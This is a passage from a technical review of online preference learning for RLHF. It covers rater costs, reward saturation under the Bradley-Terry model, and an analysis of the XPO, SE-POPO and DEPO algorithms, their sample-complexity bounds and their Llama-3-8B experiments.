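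Payments in the delivery studies give a rough idea of how long it takes to teach raters a rule. The researchers used pilot sessions to set payments that would work out to $15 an hour. People who learned a rule received $7.50, which implies that 50 comparisons took about 30 minutes, or 36 seconds each including all instruction. Sessions without that training took about half as long. Christiano and colleagues reported three to five seconds per answer, but that figure excludes the time spent learning the task.

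Teaching a rule also made people more willing to answer. The control group chose "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 9 for the group that learned regret and 3 for the group that learned summed reward.

Screening can cost more than the answers. In the 2022 study, about two thirds of the participants failed one of the checks. The experiments cost $2,145 in total, or about $1.18 for each usable answer. In the later experiments, the researchers rejected 19 of 49 people when teaching a rule and 33 of 60 when changing only the question. The published results describe people who had shown that they understood the game, so an unscreened workforce might judge long-run value less well.

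That screening, which excluded everyone who made the most obvious mistake, may also explain why the 2022 study found no minimum rate of rater error. Adding a constant chance of a random answer to the model did not improve its predictions at all, whereas Christiano and colleagues had assumed a 10% chance.

Memory becomes a problem as clips get longer. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a benchmark whose simulated raters give more weight to recent steps. A step k steps before the end of the clip counts γᵏ times as much as the last one, with γ < 1. For γ = 0.9 and a 50-step clip, the first step counts less than 1% as much as the last. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 unit, the gap such a rater perceives between two clips never exceeds 10, even though the true gap can be 50. Forgetting therefore reduces saturation, but it also hides early mistakes from the learner. This weighting is an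 assumption of the benchmark, so it does not show how quickly people forget.

Agreement between raters can be used to check whether a unit is too easy or too hard to judge. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time when they compared whole responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies an average slope of about 0.14, the same as at a reward gap of about 1.6. Unless differences in taste caused much of the disagreement, typical pairs of responses were far from saturated, even though each response was hundreds of tokens long.

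## Keeping whole-trajectory comparisons and changing the opponent

Raters can often judge a finished piece of work but not the individual steps behind it. The designer then has to compare whole trajectories, but can still change the *opponent*, the policy that produces the second option in each comparison. If the opponent is weak, an improving learner soon wins almost every time, and the raters' answers carry little information. An opponent that improves along with the learner keeps the reward gap between the two options small, even when the reward range is large. The main results come from research on language models, where a trajectory is a complete response to a prompt.

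### XPO: exploring against a fixed opponent

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model because the ideal policy's own probabilities contain the reward:

β log(π(τ) / π_ref(τ)) = R(τ) − V

Here π(τ) is the probability that the policy gives response τ. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the model before preference training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. V is the best achievable return for the prompt after subtracting this penalty, so it is the same for every response. The left-hand side can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

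If the current policy generates both responses in every pair, it may never generate the best one. Xie and colleagues prove this with a problem that has only two responses, where the reference policy very rarely generates the better one. With β = 0.01, there is a constant probability that every policy in the first 134,000 rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best penalised return.

Their algorithm, XPO, adds to DPO's objective a term that lowers the probability of the opponent's past responses. In the equation above, if π(τ) falls while the estimated return stays the same, V must rise. The learner then acts as if better responses exist than those it has seen, and gives more probability to untried ones. If these are poor, the rater's answers correct the estimate.

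XPO uses the reference policy as the opponent in every round. After T comparisons, its loss is at most of order

(V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √(C_cov log(|Π|T/δ) / T)

ignoring further logarithms. C_cov is the coverability of whole trajectories, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V_max limits the size of the rewards that a policy's probabilities can imply. Solving for T gives a number of comparisons that grows as e^(4R_max), a factor of 2.4 × 10^17 for a reward range of 10. (The paper's own summary of the number of comparisons leaves this factor out.) The slope factor κ for this range is only about e^(R_max), so the printed exponent is probably twice as large as it needs to be.

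The 2024 preprint describes the exponential in a footnote as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model and notes that all earlier guarantees contain it. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question and show that an algorithm can avoid the exponential under certain assumptions.

### SE-POPO: replacing the opponent

Their algorithm is called SE-POPO, short for Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization. It works as follows:

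1. Use the reference policy as the first opponent.
2. Keep this opponent for T rounds. In each round, the current policy and the opponent answer the same prompt, a rater picks the better response, and the algorithm refits the policy.
3. Make the learned policy the new opponent. (In the theorem, this is a random mix of the policies from all T rounds.)
4. Repeat for about R_max intervals, then return the last learned policy.

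The routine inside each interval is called POPO. It chooses the policy that maximises

log-likelihood of the answers + α × predicted chance of beating the opponent

Earlier algorithms of this type add a bonus for high predicted reward instead. The change matters because raters' answers measure win probabilities directly, whereas estimating rewards requires dividing by the slope of the sigmoid.

POPO's guarantee limits the *shortfall*, which is how much less often the learned policy beats the opponent than the best policy would. Averaged over T rounds, the shortfall is at most of order

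√(d log(|R|/δ) / T)

plus a term proportional to β, ignoring further logarithms. Here d is the number of features that determine the win probabilities, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The reward range does not appear.

The printed formula for α is the reciprocal of the correct one. It shrinks as 1/√T, but the proof works only if α grows as √T. The stated rate holds with that correction.

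### Why each interval gains reward

Suppose the best response is worth 10 and the first opponent's responses are worth 0, so the best response wins almost every comparison. If POPO's shortfall is 10 percentage points, the learned policy wins about 90% of the time. A response that wins 90% of its comparisons is worth 2.2 more than the opponent's, so if all the learned policy's responses are equally good, the new opponent's responses are worth 2.2.

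The table repeats this calculation with the same shortfall in every interval.

| Interval | Opponent's reward | Best policy's win rate | Learned policy's win rate | Learned policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100.0% | 90.0% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 100.0% | 90.0% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 99.6% | 89.6% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 96.9% | 86.9% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 82.6% | 72.6% | 9.4 |

A learner that kept the first opponent would also reach 2.2 with a shortfall of 10 points. To reach 9.4, it would need a shortfall of 0.0036 points, because responses worth 9.4 and 10 both beat a response worth 0 almost every time. The shortfall in POPO's guarantee falls as 1/√T, so by that guarantee the learner would need about 7.7 million times as many comparisons as one interval uses, while a learner that changes opponents reaches 9.4 in five intervals.

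Progress slows once the opponent is close to the best response. With a constant shortfall of 10 points, the learned policy cannot get closer than 0.4 units, so the last interval needs more precision than the early ones.

Someone who does not know R_max can watch the win rate against the current opponent. When the learned policy wins only slightly more than half the time, replacing the opponent will gain little. But a win rate near 50% can also mean the learner has stopped finding new responses, so it does not prove the policy is close to the best.

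### From win probabilities back to reward

The last interval needs a way to turn a small shortfall in win probability into a small loss of reward. Lemma 4.1 provides it. If the learned response is worth at most 1 unit more than the opponent's, then

loss of reward ≤ 20 R_max × shortfall

where both quantities compare the learned response with the best one. The factor grows linearly with the reward range instead of exponentially.

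Three cases with a reward range of 10 show what the condition does:

| Opponent | Learned | Best | Actual loss | Shortfall | Lemma's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.269 | 54 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.109 | 22 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.0066 | 1.3 (does not apply) |

In the third case, the learned response is 5 units better than the opponent's, so the condition fails, and the formula would give a limit below the actual loss. The first two cases satisfy the condition by a wide margin. At this reward range, a constant of 3.4 instead of 20 would be enough.

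The proof has two cases, depending on how often the best response beats the opponent's. If the best response wins more than 80% of the time, a learned response at most 1 unit of reward above the opponent's falls at least 5 percentage points short, because it wins at most 73% of the time. Its loss in reward is at most R_max. If the best response wins 80% of the time or less, its reward is at most 1.4 units above the opponent's. Then either the learned response still falls at least 5 points short, or both responses lie on the steep part of the sigmoid, where a difference in reward produces a clear difference in win probability.

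The lemma also holds when raters are sometimes careless. If they answer at random 10% of the time, every difference in win probability is multiplied by 0.9, so the constant rises from 20 to about 22. The fitted model must account for the random answers.

### Where the seventh power comes from

In the preprint, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best policy is of order

d R_max⁷ log(|R|/δ) / ε²

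ignoring further logarithms. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, also claims polynomial growth in the reward range but does not give an exponent.

The exponent builds up over several steps, leaving out logarithms:

1. In each interval, the shortfall is about √(d/T).
2. Some responses fail to gain a unit of reward over the opponent's. By the lemma, their share is at most about R_max √(d/T).
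3. Over R_max intervals, these shares add up to R_max² √(d/T).
4. Each failure can cost up to R_max units, so the total loss is about R_max³ √(d/T).

Setting this loss equal to ε gives T proportional to d R_max⁶/ε². There are R_max intervals, which adds the seventh factor.

The second step can be sharper. A failure there means that the learned response is at most 1 unit better than the opponent's and more than 1 unit worse than the best. Each failure has a shortfall of at least 15 percentage points, so the share of failures is at most seven times the average shortfall, with no factor of R_max. The rest of the proof then gives R_max⁵ instead of R_max⁷.

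The next table compares how the bounds grow, ignoring all other factors.

| Reward range | R_max⁵ | R_max⁷ | κ² | XPO's e^(4R_max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 128 | 91 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 3,100 | 78,000 | 23,000 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 million | 490 million | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| 20 | 3.2 million | 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^17 | 5.5 × 10^34 |

For ranges between about 1.8 and 6.6, R_max⁷ is larger than κ², so the published bound does not improve on an ordinary analysis with the correct slope factor. At a range of 20, R_max⁷ is smaller than κ² by a factor of almost 200 million.

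The number of comparisons needed must grow somewhat with the reward range. Suppose 1% of prompts have one answer worth 10 units more than the others. A learner that gets these prompts wrong loses 0.1 units on average, and it has to see about 100 prompts before one of them appears. By the same argument, a learner generally needs about R_max/ε comparisons. That is far below R_max⁷/ε², or even R_max⁵/ε², so the number actually needed could be much lower than either bound.

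### What the guarantee assumes

The most restrictive assumption is that *win probabilities* are linear in d known features. Most of the field instead assumes that *rewards* are linear, which is different because the sigmoid makes win probabilities a nonlinear function of rewards.

In the room with the rug, a route with k fewer rug steps wins with probability σ(kθ), where θ is the penalty for one step. Each k gives a different curve in θ, so one feature cannot describe them all. In the 20-row room, an exact linear description needs 21 features, one for each k from 1 to 20 and one constant. With several unknown penalties, the number of features can be much larger.

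If there are finitely many candidate reward functions, a linear description always exists, because each candidate's predicted win probability can serve as one feature. But d then equals the number of candidates, so the bound is useless when there are many of them.

Chen and colleagues also prove a version without assuming linearity. It replaces d with a coefficient that measures how large the errors in win probability can be for a new policy, relative to the errors on comparisons already collected. They do not work out how this coefficient grows with the reward range for ordinary linear rewards, so it could still grow exponentially. Logistic bandits give some reason for concern, because the worst-case guarantee of Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes still includes κ even though it measures only lost wins.

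The theorem therefore proves polynomial growth in R_max for a given d. Whether the overall growth is polynomial in a particular task depends on how d changes as R_max increases.

The proof also needs a very small β, below the order of 1/√T, and a reference policy that gives the best responses a reasonable probability. The second requirement is mild because the penalty depends only on the logarithm of that probability. The proof also assumes that the candidates include the true reward and that the algorithm maximizes its objective exactly in every round, but training a neural network guarantees neither.

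### The version that ran on a language model

The full bonus depends on how often the policy in training would beat the opponent. Computing it requires new responses from that policy during every update, though they need no labels. Chen and colleagues found this too slow and dropped the part of the bonus that involves the new responses. Like XPO's bonus, the remaining part only lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, but it passes the result through a sigmoid.

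They prove that the two bonuses differ by at most

(β/2) × D

where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the best policy is from the reference policy. If the best policy always gives the same response, D is minus the logarithm of that response's probability under the reference policy.

The limit is useful in theory, where β can be tiny, but the experiments used β = 0.1. Both bonuses lie between 0 and 1, so a limit above 1 provides no information. At β = 0.1, the limit exceeds 1 when the reference policy gives the best response a probability below about 2 in a billion, and almost any particular response of several hundred words is less likely than that.

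### Experiments with Llama-3-8B

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, for three rounds. They used a reward model instead of human raters to label the comparisons. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus. The table gives the third-round results.

| Measure | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on new prompts of the same kind | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
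| Average reward on those prompts | −2.33 | −2.09 | −2.03 |
| AlpacaEval 2 score, adjusted for length | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

The reward model used in training was also the judge for the first two measures. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench are public chat benchmarks with a different judge. SE-POPO came first on all four measures of quality, although its lead in win rate was small. On AlpacaEval 2, it leads iterative DPO by 4 points and XPO by 1.9. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates on chat benchmarks by 3 to 4 points.

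*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same scores, with error margins. The margins on the AlpacaEval 2 scores are 0.6 to 0.7 points, which would make SE-POPO's lead on that benchmark convincing, but the win rates are still too close to tell the methods apart. However, the figures do not look like an independent repeat. For all three methods, the average rewards on new prompts in the first two rounds match those of Chen and colleagues to two decimal places, even though the stated margins are 0.22 to 0.37.

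None of this tests the claim about scaling, because the experiment did not include the method's main feature. In all three methods, the current policy generated both responses in each pair, so the methods had the same type of opponent and differed only in their bonuses. The weight on the bonus was zero in the third round, so any advantage there came from the first two rounds. Chen and colleagues also chose the weights for XPO and SE-POPO partly by their performance on AlpacaEval, so comparing those scores with iterative DPO's is less fair.

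A direct test would use a simulated rater and multiply its rewards by 1, 2, 4 and so on, leaving the noise unchanged. It would then count the comparisons each method needs to get within a set distance of the best policy. If the theory holds in practice, the count should grow much faster with a fixed opponent than with a changing one.

Response length also complicates the results, because SE-POPO's responses were about 4% longer than iterative DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, which encourages the policy to make the opponent's responses less likely and so favours longer ones. They expect the full bonus to counteract the effect, but they could not run it. The reward model's judgments, unlike the AlpacaEval 2 score, are not adjusted for length.

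### Comparing two opponents directly

Chen and colleagues did change the opponent in a smaller experiment, in which they ran iterative DPO twice. The current policy generated both responses in one run, while the reference policy generated the second response in the other. They then measured each learned policy's average reward and how often it beat the starting model.

The printed third-round rewards appear to be swapped. They show a better result for the run with the reference opponent (−0.02 against −2.63), but the accompanying text describes the opposite, with rewards under the reference opponent changing little between the second and third rounds. The main results also list −0.02 for third-round iterative DPO, where the current policy wrote both responses, and Zhang and colleagues report −2.63 for the reference opponent in a similar experiment with their own algorithm. The table below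 corrects the swap.

| Second response written by | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 2 | Average reward, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 87.0% | 91.2% | −3.35 | −0.02 |
| Reference policy | 86.8% | 89.4% | −4.09 | −2.63 |

With this correction, the final rewards differ by 2.6 units but the win rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, as expected from saturation. Both policies beat the starting model so often that the win rate barely shows which is better, just as comparing each good run with the poor one in the three-run example could not show which good run was better. A designer who tracks only the win rate against the starting model could miss most of the difference.

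The experiment supports replacing a weak opponent but does not show how often to replace it. It changed the opponent every round, whereas SE-POPO's guarantee requires a fixed opponent within each interval. Xie and colleagues warn that the current policy can fail to explore if it generates both responses and β is small. Holding the opponent fixed for a while keeps the learner's target stable, and XPO's analysis also allows some intermediate choices, such as drawing the opponent at random from all earlier policies.

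### Later algorithms

Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm called DEPO, which gives a larger bonus to pairs of responses that differ in ways earlier comparisons have not covered. It measures coverage with the same kind of score as REGIME. The total shortfall in win probability over T rounds is at most of order

e^(O(S)) d √T

plus a term that does not depend on S, where S is the limit on reward gaps. The exponential returns even though the guarantee concerns win probabilities. DEPO's bonus needs a margin of error for the reward gap, and the proof calculates this margin by dividing by the smallest slope of the sigmoid. On the other hand, DEPO assumes linear rewards, which is more natural than SE-POPO's linear win probabilities.

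A second version of the guarantee replaces d√T with √(dT/γ), where γ measures how evenly the comparisons cover the features. This bound never improves on the first, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an improvement for well-covered tasks. Their feature vectors have length at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d. At γ = 1/d, √(dT/γ) equals d√T, and for smaller γ it is larger.

DEPO did somewhat better than SE-POPO in their experiments, with an AlpacaEval 2 score of 41.6 against 40.1. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, treating whichever of two programs passed more tests as the better one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

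| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| SE-POPO's bonus | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

Chen and colleagues motivate SE-POPO with tasks that have correct and incorrect answers, but here its bonus performed about the same as XPO's. As in the earlier experiments, the methods used the same type of opponent, so we can infer little from the result about the effect of changing the opponent.

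Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues give guarantees for greedy sampling, but they leave the question open because they assume rewards between 0 and 1.

### Tasks with many steps and random outcomes

SE-POPO's analysis treats a whole response as one action. Chen and colleagues leave token-by-token analysis and multi-turn conversations to future work. XPO's guarantee covers tasks with many steps, provided each action leads to a predictable next state. Text generation meets this condition because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

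Random outcomes cause a deeper problem for a changing opponent. SE-POPO's proof relies on the best response having the highest chance of beating any opponent. This holds when each response has one fixed reward, but can fail when the same policy produces different runs. On the polished patch, crossing has the higher expected reward, yet it beats going round in only 47% of comparisons. If the opponent goes round, a learner that also goes round wins 50% of the time. Its shortfall is then negative even though it chose the worse policy, so Lemma 4.1 no longer limits its loss.

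DPO has a related difficulty, which Xie and colleagues point out: when transitions are random, the equation linking a policy's probabilities to the reward no longer holds for each trajectory. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen and colleagues, handles random transitions over many steps, but its opponent is a fixed reference policy. A version with a changing opponent would have to fit the reward of each outcome and then average, or ask raters to compare batches of runs as BSAD does.
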